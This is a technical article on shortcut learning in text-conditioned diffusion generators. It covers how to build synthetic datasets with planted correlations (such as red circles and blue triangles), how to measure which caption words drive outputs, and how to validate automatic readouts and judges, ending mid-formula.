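# Shortcut learning in text-conditioned generators: comparing the rule that made the data with the rule the model learned

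## What a shortcut is in a model that generates from text

A text-conditioned generator is a machine-learning model that produces an output to match a written prompt. The output is usually a picture, but it can also be sound, video or a time series. The model learns from examples paired with captions, and after enough pairs it can produce outputs for captions that never occurred in training. Shortcut learning occurs when the model fits those pairs using a different rule from the one that made them. For example, an image model may draw a banana yellow because the prompt contains the word "banana", while making little use of the colour word. Most people who ask for a banana want a yellow one, so the problem would go largely unnoticed until someone asked for a blue one.

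It is hard to tell whether this has happened in a model trained on photographs and captions from the web, because nobody wrote down the rule that connects the two. Many researchers therefore train small models on artificial data. A program draws simple shapes and writes the captions, so the researchers know how each word should affect the image and can measure whether it does. Most of these models are diffusion models, as are Stable Diffusion and many other image generators.

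### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program takes a picture $x$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ by an amount that depends on a time step $t$, and passes the noisy picture $x_t$ to a neural network together with the caption $c$. The network estimates the noise, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the average squared error small:

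$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

A caption lowers the loss only by helping the model predict the picture underneath the noise, and the model can use any word that helps. No term in the loss refers to colours, shapes or correctness.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the sampler removes part of it. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so a different seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. Large structure appears first and detail later, and later steps usually don't undo what the early steps set. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". The first steps produced a night sky and a moon, and the later steps did not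 change the scene to daylight.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a text encoder then turns each token into a vector of numbers. The simplest encoder is a look-up table with one fixed vector per token. Pretrained encoders such as T5, a language model from Google, also mix in information from the rest of the prompt, so the vector for "circle" in "a red circle" differs from the vector for "circle" in "a blue circle". These vectors are called contextual embeddings, and they make it harder to say what a single word does. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models with both kinds of encoder to draw two shapes in the arrangement given by the prompt. Both kinds of model learned the task, but in the T5 version, hiding the words for the spatial relation had little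 effect because the encoder had already copied that information into the vector of the second shape word.

The picture under construction reads from these vectors through cross-attention layers. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, describe the version that many later systems adopted, in a design that also runs the denoising on a compressed form of the image to save computation. Each location in the image supplies a query vector, and each token supplies a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ the length of a key, the layer computes

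$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores every location against every token. The softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the tokens' values mixed by those weights. A patch where a circle is forming could take its colour from the value of "red", or from the value of "circle" if training has encoded a colour in it.

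One more ingredient changes the results a good deal. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replace the caption with an empty prompt $\varnothing$ in a random fraction of training examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without text. At sampling time they combine the two estimates:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

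At $w=0$ this is the plain conditional model. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever difference the caption makes, which usually gives cleaner but less varied pictures.

### Two rules for the same data

A program that makes training pairs determines which outputs are correct for each caption and how often each should appear. This distribution of correct outputs $x$ given the caption $c$ is the ground-truth rule, $p^*(x \mid c)$. The trained model samples from its own distribution, $p_\theta(x \mid c)$, and the mapping from prompt to output that this defines is the model's implicit rule. Researchers can't read the implicit rule directly from the weights, so they infer it from samples or from the network's internal activity, and they describe it in terms of which caption words change which attributes.

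A shortcut is an implicit rule that agrees with the ground-truth rule on the training distribution but fails when cues that occurred together in training no longer do. The idea comes from work on classifiers, models that assign a label to an input, and its best-known statement is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on images that broke the layout, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on images from the same distribution can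 tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on the training data and on fresh data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically.

A model can rely on one cue even when another predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used classification datasets with two hidden features, and varied separately how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. When the less predictive feature was sufficiently easier to extract, networks came to rely on it. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

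### Red circles and blue triangles

The star and moon problem has a close counterpart for text. In an invented dataset, every caption has the form "a {red or blue} {circle or triangle}", and a program draws the shape on a plain background. The ground-truth rule is that the colour word always sets the shape's colour. The program also makes most circles red and most triangles blue. This is a planted correlation, and the experimenter chooses its strength. The shape word is therefore also a predictor, and a model could in principle use either word to choose the colour.

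| Caption | In training | Colour under the true rule | Colour under the shape-word shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red circle | common | red | red |
| a blue circle | rare | blue | red |
| a red triangle | rare | red | blue |
| a blue triangle | common | blue | blue |

The conflict prompts are "a blue circle" and "a red triangle", where the two rules disagree. If the planted correlation were perfect, neither caption would occur in training and the data would contain no evidence against the shortcut. If a few such pairs do occur, the colour word is strictly the better predictor, and only something like the difference in ease that Hermann and colleagues studied would lead a model to rely on the shape word. They score a classifier's reliance on the shortcut feature relative to an optimal classifier, because some reliance is statistically justified in their data. In the shapes example, no reliance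 is justified because the colour word completely determines the colour, so any influence of the shape word on colour is a departure from the true rule.

In a text-conditioned generator, the misleading cue is in the prompt and the picture is the output, whereas for the star and moon classifier the cue was in the input picture.

Studies disagree on whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classified inputs with generative models by choosing the label under which each input is most probable. They argue that a model of the whole input has to learn more than a few convenient features. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, their method reached 79.4 percent accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, compared with 32.2 percent for standard training. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues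 (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite in text and in small synthetic tasks. When they tied writing style to sentiment in 90 percent of training reviews, their generative classifier's worst-group accuracy dropped to nearly zero, compared with about 27 percent for a conventional classifier. They attribute this to the generative model learning the planted link as part of the data distribution.

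Both results concern cues inside the output $x$ and settle little about cues inside the prompt $c$. The training loss requires a text-to-image model to account for the colour of every circle, but not to get that colour from the colour word. A model that predicts colour from the words in a prompt is in roughly the same position as a classifier, and has the same opportunities to learn a shortcut.

Errors are also harder to spot in a generator than in a classifier. A classifier that labels a star "moon" is visibly wrong. A generator given the prompt "a blue circle" produces a new picture for every seed, and the true rule permits many of them, since the circle can be in any position. One red circle in a hundred samples may be an accident of sampling, but sixty are evidence about the rule the model learned. A test for shortcuts therefore has to measure the share of errors over many samples, and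 that share depends on guidance.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that nine in ten training circles are red, that the model reproduces this proportion under the empty prompt, and that without guidance it draws "a blue circle" blue 40 percent of the time. In the idealised picture from which Ho and Salimans start, guidance samples from a distribution proportional to

$$p_\theta(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_\theta(x)}\right)^{w}$$

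where $p_\theta(x)$ is the distribution under the empty prompt. At $w=1$ the odds of blue against red become $(0.4/0.6)^2 \times 9 = 4$, so 80 percent of the circles come out blue. A model on which the word "blue" had no effect, and which drew one blue circle in ten, would stay at one in ten. Ho and Salimans caution that the estimates of real networks need not match this ideal, so the figures are only a guide. Still, guidance can make a half-learned rule look like a well-learned one, and any measured rule belongs to a model together with its sampler settings.

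A good-looking picture is also weak evidence that a model has learned the rule that made the data. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model without captions on drawings of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. About 30 percent of 2,000 generated images lacked one of these elements, and only one image put the shadow on the wrong side of the pole. But the shadow lengths did not follow the exact geometry that held in every training image. They also show that a model can get such relations wrong and still do well on FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. A red circle drawn for "a blue circle" is a milder version of the same problem, since nothing is wrong with the picture itself.

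### Why natural data seldom settle the matter

Large image models behave in ways that resemble shortcuts. Huberman and colleagues, who also draw the link to the classifier literature, report that the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often yields a butterfly on a flower. In *GenColorBench*, Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested image models on colour with more than 44,000 prompts and found that objects with a strong typical colour, such as bananas, were harder to get right. The difficulty seems to persist in recent systems. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes an attempt to get pictures with atypical attributes from Google's Gemini. The acceptance rates are consistent with a preference for familiar attributes, although some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or of poor quality.

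A shortcut from "banana" to yellow would explain the benchmark result, but a model may also fail on a colour because it has not learned the colour's name well. Butt and colleagues found that models handle basic colours better than intermediate ones, which is consistent with this second explanation. Deciding between the two requires knowing how often each object word occurred with each colour in training, and outsiders don't have that information for most large models. Captions make the problem worse because people leave out what is obvious, and few write "yellow banana". More data of the same kind would probably not remove the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcut opportunities reflect real regularities, such as cows standing on grass, and these survive in very large datasets.

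Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, reproduced the effect of such omissions, starting from the example of a generator that drew a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry". They trained a small diffusion model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then tested it on "blue triangle", a combination it had not seen in training. With complete captions, it drew blue triangles. As they hid the word "red" in more of the red-triangle captions, the test triangles turned purple, and finally red when the word was always missing. The correlation here comes from missing words rather than the lopsided counts of the invented example, but in both cases the shape word comes to influence the colour the model draws.

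In that experiment, a purple triangle is wrong under both the true rule and the rule "triangles are red", so a failed prompt does not by itself identify the shortcut. With half the captions masked, three of five training runs still failed on the ordinary prompt after 2,000 training steps, although exaggerating the colour input produced correct blue triangles after about 1,000. The model could therefore produce the right output well before it did so reliably from the ordinary prompt.

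Comparing the two rules therefore means answering three questions. The first is how often the output obeys the true rule, for example how often "a blue circle" produces a blue circle. The second is which words affect the output, for example whether the colour changes when only "blue" changes, and whether it also changes when only "circle" does. The third is what rule the model follows where it departs from the true one.

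## Building a dataset whose rule is known

Answering those questions requires a dataset built for the purpose. The researcher has to decide which attributes vary, how the program draws them, how the captions describe them, which correlation to plant and which combinations to hold out for testing. Each decision limits how the researcher can interpret a later failure. If a model draws a red circle for "a blue circle", the error is evidence of a shortcut only if nothing else in the dataset explains it.

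### Factors and pictures

The first step is to list the factors, which are the attributes that differ between pictures, and the values each can take. In the running example, the captions name the colour and shape, while position varies at random and is not captioned. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, use six factors (size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape) and give each model between one and four to learn. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, built separate datasets of rendered scenes for colour, spatial relations and counting. Their colour dataset always shows a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, at random positions. Because the objects are always the same, an unfamiliar object can't be the cause of a wrong colour.

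A factor that the captions leave out can stay fixed or vary at random. Fixing it makes outputs easier to score but leaves fewer different pictures. With a fixed position, the red and blue circles and triangles make only four pictures, which a model could memorise. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models to draw between one and ten spheres. Accuracy was close to perfect with 2,000 training images, when the models mostly reproduced those images. It fell sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images, and recovered only as the dataset grew to 100,000. A high score on a small dataset may therefore not mean the model has learned a general rule, so random positions are worth using even though they make scoring harder.

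The drawings should also be plain enough for software to read. When Sethi and colleagues tested new combinations of shape and count, most of the pictures contained touching objects, which the scoring software treated as a single object. Measured shape accuracy was about 10 percent, but this is weak evidence of whether the individual shapes were right.

Teaching the model to draw single objects before the main experiment can help. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with small icons before training the model to stack two of them. Later errors were then unlikely to come from an inability to draw single icons.

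### Captions

A caption grammar is a template with slots. In "a {colour} {shape}", the colour and shape words carry information, and "a" is filler because it occurs in every caption. Filler should have no influence on the picture, so it provides a zero baseline for later measurements of token influence. Filler that varies makes a stricter test. If the program chooses between "a red circle" and "here is a red circle" at random, independently of the picture, any effect of "here is" on the drawing is a departure from the true rule.

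Instead of writing captions, Sethi and colleagues turn each attribute value directly into one token, and Jeong and colleagues mostly use a code with one slot per value. This removes any doubt about whether the model processed the wording correctly, but it also removes the text encoder, where some shortcuts may arise.

The choice of text encoder can limit what an image model learns before training starts. Chang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of several encoders to tell which of two nouns belonged on top. With CLIP, an encoder that many image generators use, accuracy never passed 75 percent. With T5, it stayed above 93 percent even for nouns absent from the classifiers' training data. An image model that uses CLIP may therefore get the arrangement wrong partly because the information is hard to extract from CLIP's output. The image network can also lack information it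 needs. Chang and colleagues' first experiments failed until they gave this network an explicit encoding of position, which most open-source diffusion code leaves out. Either problem could cause errors that look like shortcut learning but have a different cause.

The form of the training captions also limits which test prompts are fair. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, used four clusters of points to stand for white dogs, black dogs, white cats and black cats. A model trained on single words such as "black" and "dog" combined them fairly well when prompted with "black dog". A model trained only on two-word captions had more trouble with "cat" alone. Under strong guidance, its samples landed between the two cat clusters, where there was hardly any training data, and their divergence from the correct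 distribution (ideally zero) rose from 1.20 to 23.78. For the shapes dataset, "a circle" without a colour is therefore a poor test unless some training captions also omit the colour, because an odd result could come from the unfamiliar form of the prompt.

Templates can also distort how often each kind of caption occurs. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) describes a training file of 50,000 prompts, about 29 percent of which ask for a specific number of objects. The counting template allows so few combinations that these prompts make up only 0.5 percent of the distinct prompts. A dataset description should give both figures, because a model may train on many examples of a task but very few distinct ones.

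### How much evidence the data hold against the shortcut

How to interpret a failure depends on the strength of the planted correlation. Let $q$ be the share of captions whose shape and colour match the planted pattern ("a red circle" or "a blue triangle"), and let circles and triangles be equally common.

At $q=1$ the true rule and the shape-word shortcut fit the training data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not change this. A model that learns the shortcut therefore shows a bias toward one of the two rules rather than a failure to fit the data. We can call the shortcut wrong only because we know which rule the program used to generate the data.

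At $q=0.95$, however, the two rules disagree on 500 of 10,000 captions, so the training data can distinguish them. A model that uses only the shape word, always drawing circles red and triangles blue, gets the colour wrong on those 500 captions.

A generator that ignored the colour word would probably do somewhat worse than that. The training loss rewards matching the distribution of the data, so the best such a generator could do is copy the proportions, drawing 95 percent of circles red and 5 percent blue whatever colour the caption gives. It would be wrong on 5 percent of the agreeing captions and 95 percent of the conflicting ones, which comes to $2q(1-q)$, or 9.5 percent overall. The last column of the table gives the information that only the colour word supplies, which is the uncertainty about the colour that remains once the shape is known, $H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$.

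| $q$ | Conflicting captions in 10,000 | Errors if the model always draws the usual colour | Errors if it copies the proportions | Information only in the colour word (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 2% | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5% | 9.5% | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10% | 18% | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 2,500 | 25% | 37.5% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

These percentages overstate how strongly training pushes a diffusion model to use the colour word. Ignoring the word increases the loss only at higher noise levels, because at lower levels the noisy picture still shows the shape's colour and the network can predict it without the caption.

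The 500 conflicting examples also have to include both blue circles and red triangles. If they were all blue circles, training would contain no red triangles, and a mixed rule would fit every example. Under that rule, circles take their colour from the colour word and triangles are always blue. Park and colleagues' experiment had this form, so it tested how the model extends its rule to a new case.

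Setting $q=1$ shows which rule the model learns when more than one fits the data. A value slightly below 1 shows whether it still learns that rule when a few examples contradict it. At $q=0.5$ the correlation is gone, so this is the control. If a model still draws blue circles badly at this setting, something other than the correlation is causing the problem.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, similarly varied the strength of a shortcut, with good controls, in models that match images to captions. They added a number to the end of each caption and pasted the same digits onto the image. When every image had its own number, a model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned CLIP both scored perfectly on test items that included the numbers. Without the numbers, the model trained from scratch dropped to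 roughly zero, and CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning. Numbers in only the captions or only the images did little or no harm, so the damage came from the link between the two. The larger the range they drew the numbers from, the worse the models did without them. The same design can be used for generators, but the size of the effect may not carry over because these models only compare images and captions.

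### Why one cue beats another

At $q=0.95$ a model may still rely on the shape word if that word is easier to use. Hermann and colleagues call this ease a cue's availability, and how often the cue gives the right answer its predictivity. In their synthetic data, each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden features, a possible shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. The predictivity of feature $i$ is

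$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The program then mixes both features into a list of 100 numbers and multiplies each feature by its own scaling factor. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

To see which feature a trained classifier uses, they test it on an even grid of 900 feature pairs, where the two features are unrelated. With $\hat y_i$ as the classifier's decision on pair $i$, coded 0 or 1, and $n$ as the number of pairs,

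$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance is $+1$ for a classifier that follows only the shortcut feature and $-1$ for one that follows only the core feature.

Hermann and colleagues then put the two features into pictures as the colours of a circle and a square. A standard image classifier showed the same bias towards the circle when it was four times as available, measured by size. In the Waterbirds images, deleting patches of the background or removing its colour improved recognition of birds in front of misleading backgrounds. In their theory of simple networks, a nonlinear network always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

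These experiments concern classifiers and the contents of images, so they apply to captions only by analogy. The share $q$ sets the predictivity of the shape word, while the colour word's predictivity is always 1. The analogy suggests also varying which word is easier for the model to use. Repeating the shape word in each caption, or replacing "blue" with a rare name that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, might do this without changing $q$.

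The two properties may be harder to separate once training starts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label. This is compatible with the work of Hermann and colleagues, who set availability when they build the data, because the later measure comes from a model's behaviour. But the result is a reason not to treat measured availability as a fixed property of a word. The same paper found that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns late, so it is safer to plant one correlation at a time.

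The order of the training examples also matters. In the classifier experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a texture that was highly predictive early in training led to high accuracy on matching images and frequent failures on conflicting ones. A less predictive texture did less damage, but later training on shortcut-rich data could quickly undo the benefit. For the shapes dataset, the simplest precaution is to shuffle the 500 conflicting examples among the rest, so that $q$ means the same thing throughout training.

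### Which combinations to leave out

Besides planting a correlation, the researcher usually holds some combinations out of training to test whether the model can combine familiar words in new ways. How well it does depends heavily on what remains in the training data. Chang and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this dependence for relations between two objects. They treat a relation as a set of roles that objects fill, which can be visual (top and bottom of the picture) or linguistic (subject and object of the caption). In "a cup is at the bottom of a book", the cup is the subject and fills the bottom role.

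Their first measure, completeness, asks what share of the set of objects $C$ ever fills a given role $p$ in the dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{Completeness}(p)=\frac{|\{c\in C : c \text{ fills } p \text{ somewhere in } D\}|}{|C|}$$

The score for the whole dataset is the average over roles, weighted by how often each role occurs. The other measure, balance, asks how evenly one object $c$ is spread over the $M$ roles:

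$$\mathrm{Balance}(c)=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{p}P(p\mid c)\,\log P(p\mid c)$$

The dataset's score here is the average of its objects' scores. An object that is on top half the time scores 1, one that is on top nine times in ten scores 0.47, and one that is always on top scores 0. The same formulas apply to circles and triangles, with colours in place of roles. Balance then equals $H(q)$ from the earlier table, so at $q=0.95$ the dataset is complete but its balance is only 0.29. At $q=1$ its completeness falls to one half.

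In the synthetic experiments, Chang and colleagues stacked icons in pairs, drawing on sets of 30 to 90 icons, and captioned each pair to show which icon was "on top of" or "at the bottom of" the other. They trained a diffusion model with 350 million parameters on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. With visually incomplete data, test accuracy never reached 100 percent and stayed below 50 percent for the smaller icon sets. Poor visual balance was mainly a problem when there were few icons. Skew in the linguistic roles usually delayed success but did not prevent it. With complete and balanced data, the model reached perfect accuracy for every number of icons, although those training sets covered a small share of the possible pairs.

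They repeated the test with photographs of 15 household objects side by side and drew training subsets of similar coverage from 308 images. The table gives the results for skew in the visual roles.

| Completeness of the two roles (%) | Balance (%) | Accuracy on new pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 63 | 18.8 |
| 80 and 73 | 77 | 19.5 |
| 87 and 87 | 75 | 25.9 |
| 100 and 100 | 73 | 10.2 |
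| 100 and 100 | 88 | 28.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 48.6 |

Chang and colleagues describe this as a consistent trend, but the fourth row is an exception, since a complete dataset with a balance of 73 percent did worst. With so few images, some of these differences may be noise. The last three rows do support the case for balance, because they all have the same completeness. Similar skew in the linguistic roles mattered less, with accuracy between 57 and 67 percent. Ordinary caption data are often far more skewed than any of these subsets. Flickr30k is a collection of captioned photographs, and visual balance was 36 percent in the part that describes one thing above another.

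Chang and colleagues also concluded that coverage, the share of possible combinations that occur in training, predicts success poorly. Sethi and colleagues later found a bigger role for coverage. They trained models on four shapes and eight colours, varying how many of the 32 combinations occurred while keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on new combinations rose with coverage, even though each combination then had fewer images. More images per combination brought no consistent gain. Other pairs of factors needed more coverage than colour and shape. For colour and count, accuracy on the count rose from 38 percent at a quarter of the combinations to 97 percent at three quarters. Results also varied widely across the six training runs at the lower coverage, so one run is not enough to judge a design.

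The two findings are probably compatible. Sethi and colleagues chose their training combinations so that every value appeared at least once, and higher coverage paired each value with more others. In a further experiment, accuracy on new combinations was near 40 percent when each shape occurred with two colours on average, between 59 and 100 percent with four, and 100 percent with six or more. Chang and colleagues' skewed datasets, by contrast, could have high coverage even when some objects never filled one of the roles. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found that vision models generalised better with more values and more combinations, but not with more data of the same kind.

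To choose which combinations to leave out, Jeong and colleagues arranged ten values of one factor against ten of another in a grid and removed whole diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. Every row and column then loses the same number of cells, so all values stay equally common and have the same number of partners. They removed up to eight of the ten diagonals and refilled the dataset to its original size. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more diagonals were removed, least for colours and most for spatial relations.

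Holding out one diagonal of the running example's two-by-two grid would leave only red circles and blue triangles, which is the case $q=1$. With two values per factor, a researcher can't hold out combinations evenly without also planting a perfect correlation, which is a strong reason to use more values. A grid of four shapes and eight colours has enough combinations to plant a correlation in one part and hold out combinations in another.

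The reserved combinations need a validation set separate from their test set, so that researchers can choose when to stop training, or which settings to keep, without using the test set. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) has separate validation and test sets for both familiar and new combinations, in addition to its training set. Validating only on familiar combinations can mislead. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, a 2026 study of how well models interpret scenes, less diverse training data raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones.

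### Cues that nobody meant to plant

The instructions in a program that generates data may create correlations that the programmer did not notice. Suppose the program sometimes writes "an upright triangle" instead of "a triangle" for variety. Longer captions then always describe triangles, and since most triangles are blue, caption length predicts colour. Word position can cause a similar problem. If every caption about two icons said "on top of", the first noun would always belong at the top and the model could ignore the relation. Chang and colleagues avoid this by using both "on top of" and "at the bottom of".

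Other cues come from the drawing code. If the program rejects positions where a shape would cross the edge of the picture, large shapes will be closer to the centre on average than small ones, which links size to location. Shapes of equal width can also differ in area. A circle 20 pixels across covers about 314 pixels, while an equilateral triangle with 20-pixel sides covers about 173. A model could tell the two apart by the amount of colour, much as the star and moon classifier could have counted white pixels.

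These problems may not show up in total counts. Chang and colleagues found that datasets led to poor results when every icon was equally common overall but very unevenly divided between top and bottom. Counts have to be broken down by role, or by whatever pair of attributes the test concerns.

A simple baseline predictor exposes most cues in the captions. The researcher deletes the word that should determine an attribute and fits a basic model, such as a frequency table or a logistic regression, to predict the attribute from the rest of the caption. In the running example, deleting the colour word leaves only the shape word, and the best guess of the colour from the shape is right with frequency $q$. At $q=0.95$, the predictor should therefore score 95 percent, and a higher score means that something else in the caption helps predict the colour.

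The check is more sensitive in the control dataset, where $q=0.5$ and the predictor should be right half the time. With 10,000 captions the standard error is half a percentage point, so a score of 52 percent would be hard to attribute to chance. Separate runs on caption length, the first word and each filler phrase show where the information comes from. The predictor can only find cues it receives as inputs, so it is also worth running it on the positions, sizes and areas that the drawing program recorded.

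*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that people who write visual tests do a related exercise to expose shortcuts that work without the image. For generators, the corresponding step is to run the predictor on the test prompts too, because a cue found only in the conflict prompts would distort the result just as badly. Cues are easy to remove at this stage, since the program can draw another 10,000 pictures in minutes.

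## Scoring generated outputs against the rule

A trained model can draw thousands of pictures for one prompt, too many to check by eye. Researchers therefore use a readout, an automatic procedure that recovers attributes such as colour and shape from each picture. A scoring program then compares those attributes with the caption. A mistake in the readout can look like a mistake in the model, so researchers need to know the readout's error rate before they interpret the scores.

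### From a picture to a verdict

For the red and blue shapes, the readout can be a short, standard image-processing routine. It marks the pixels that differ from the background, groups touching pixels into regions and checks that there is exactly one region. The region's average colour gives the colour, and its outline gives the shape. For a region with area $A$ and perimeter $P$, the quantity $4\pi A/P^2$ is 1 for a perfect circle and about 0.60 for an equilateral triangle, so a cut-off near 0.8 separates the two.

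Han and colleagues read their drawings of a sun, a pole and a shadow in much the same way. Their software selected pixels using the colour ranges from the drawing program. It then counted the elements and marked a picture as invalid if one was missing. It also located points such as the centre of the sun and the tip of the shadow, and computed lengths from them.

The colour ranges affect what counts as unreadable. A readout that detects only red and blue will miss a purple triangle, which is the kind of erroneous output Park and colleagues saw when they hid colour words. A better readout detects any shape that stands out from the background and labels it "other colour" if it is neither red nor blue.

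Scoring each attribute separately also shows which ones a model gets right. Wang, Fan and Pan gave each of their two-shape pictures four scores of 0 or 1: whether the right colours were present, whether the right shapes were present, whether each shape had its own colour, and whether the arrangement was correct. Models learned these in roughly that order during training. A single pass-or-fail score would have hidden the stage at which a model drew a red circle and a blue square when the prompt asked for a blue circle and a red square.

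Unreadable pictures should be counted separately. Suppose that 1,000 samples for "a blue circle" contain 630 blue circles, 70 red circles and 300 pictures that the readout can't interpret. Rule accuracy is then 63 percent of all samples but 90 percent of the readable ones. If the 300 pictures do contain recognisable shapes that the readout missed, the true figure could be anywhere from 63 to 93 percent. Looking at a few dozen of them usually shows whether the problem is in the model's drawing or in the readout.

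### Detectors, classifiers and judges

Hand-written readouts like these work because the researcher knows exactly what the program can draw. Their mistakes are easy to trace, such as when Sethi and colleagues' software counted touching objects as one. The readouts are of little use for photographs, where a banana's outline varies and the lighting changes its colour.

A trained classifier can handle more variety, but it can learn a shortcut of its own. A classifier trained to recognise colour on the shapes dataset with the planted correlation may rely partly on shape and label some blue circles red. The generator would then appear to follow the shortcut even when it had drawn the right colour. Training the classifier on the control dataset, where colour and shape are unrelated, avoids this.

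Classifiers can also be unreliable at exact measurements. Han and colleagues trained several to tell drawings that followed a precise geometric rule from ones that followed only a looser version of it. With three classes to choose from, the classifiers were 60 to 80 percent accurate on clean test images. The researchers' hand-written readout measured the same lengths directly and recovered the rule almost perfectly from the training images.

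Benchmarks for large image models often use pretrained detectors. GenEval, one of the best known, uses Mask2Former to find the objects a prompt asks for. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complex prompts, describes an audit of 227 pictures from its generator that GenEval had marked as failures. The language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7 percent) to be correct, including 29 of the 41 failures on colour prompts. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it doesn't show how often GenEval passed incorrect ones, and GPT-5.5 may have made errors too. Still, it suggests that most of the failures recorded for that generator were detector errors.

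The alternative is a vision-language judge, a model that takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Such a judge can handle almost any prompt, but its errors are harder to predict. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples of automatic evaluators scoring meaning inaccurately or struggling with negation and counting. The paper also introduces a competing evaluator, so its examples are better evidence that these errors occur than of how common they are.

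One safeguard is to use two judges. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a second, independently developed model answers the same questions as the official judge of GenEval 2, the successor to GenEval. Agreement between them is reassuring, but both may have learned the same associations from web images. A judge that tends to label bananas yellow whatever their actual colour could share the shortcut being tested. Asking the judge "what colour is the fruit?" without showing it the prompt should at least prevent the prompt from biasing its answer.

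### Checking the readout on known answers

Synthetic data make validation easy because the drawing program records the right answer for every training image. Han and colleagues ran their readout on the training drawings before using it on generated ones. They plotted the two sides of each geometric rule against each other, and the fitted lines nearly coincided with the true ones. They found that enlarging the images from 32 to 128 pixels a side made the measurements precise enough for this check.

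For the shapes dataset, the researcher should break the results down by combination of color and shape. At $q=0.95$, a readout could get a fifth of the blue circles and red triangles wrong and still be 99 percent accurate overall.

Generated pictures are often blurrier than training images, so a readout that does well on the training set may do worse on them. Comparing the readout with hand labels for a few hundred generated pictures can test this. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) did this on a larger scale, with labels for about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators. A classifier with about 97 percent accuracy misjudged the share of female faces by 4.98 percent of its true value. Correcting for the classifier's known error rates reduced this error to 0.62 percent. Some fairness improvements reported in earlier papers were smaller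 than the uncorrected error.

### Correcting a rate for readout errors

Let $p$ be the true share of pictures that satisfy the rule. The readout passes a correct picture with probability $a$, its sensitivity, and fails an incorrect one with probability $b$, its specificity. The share it passes is then, on average,

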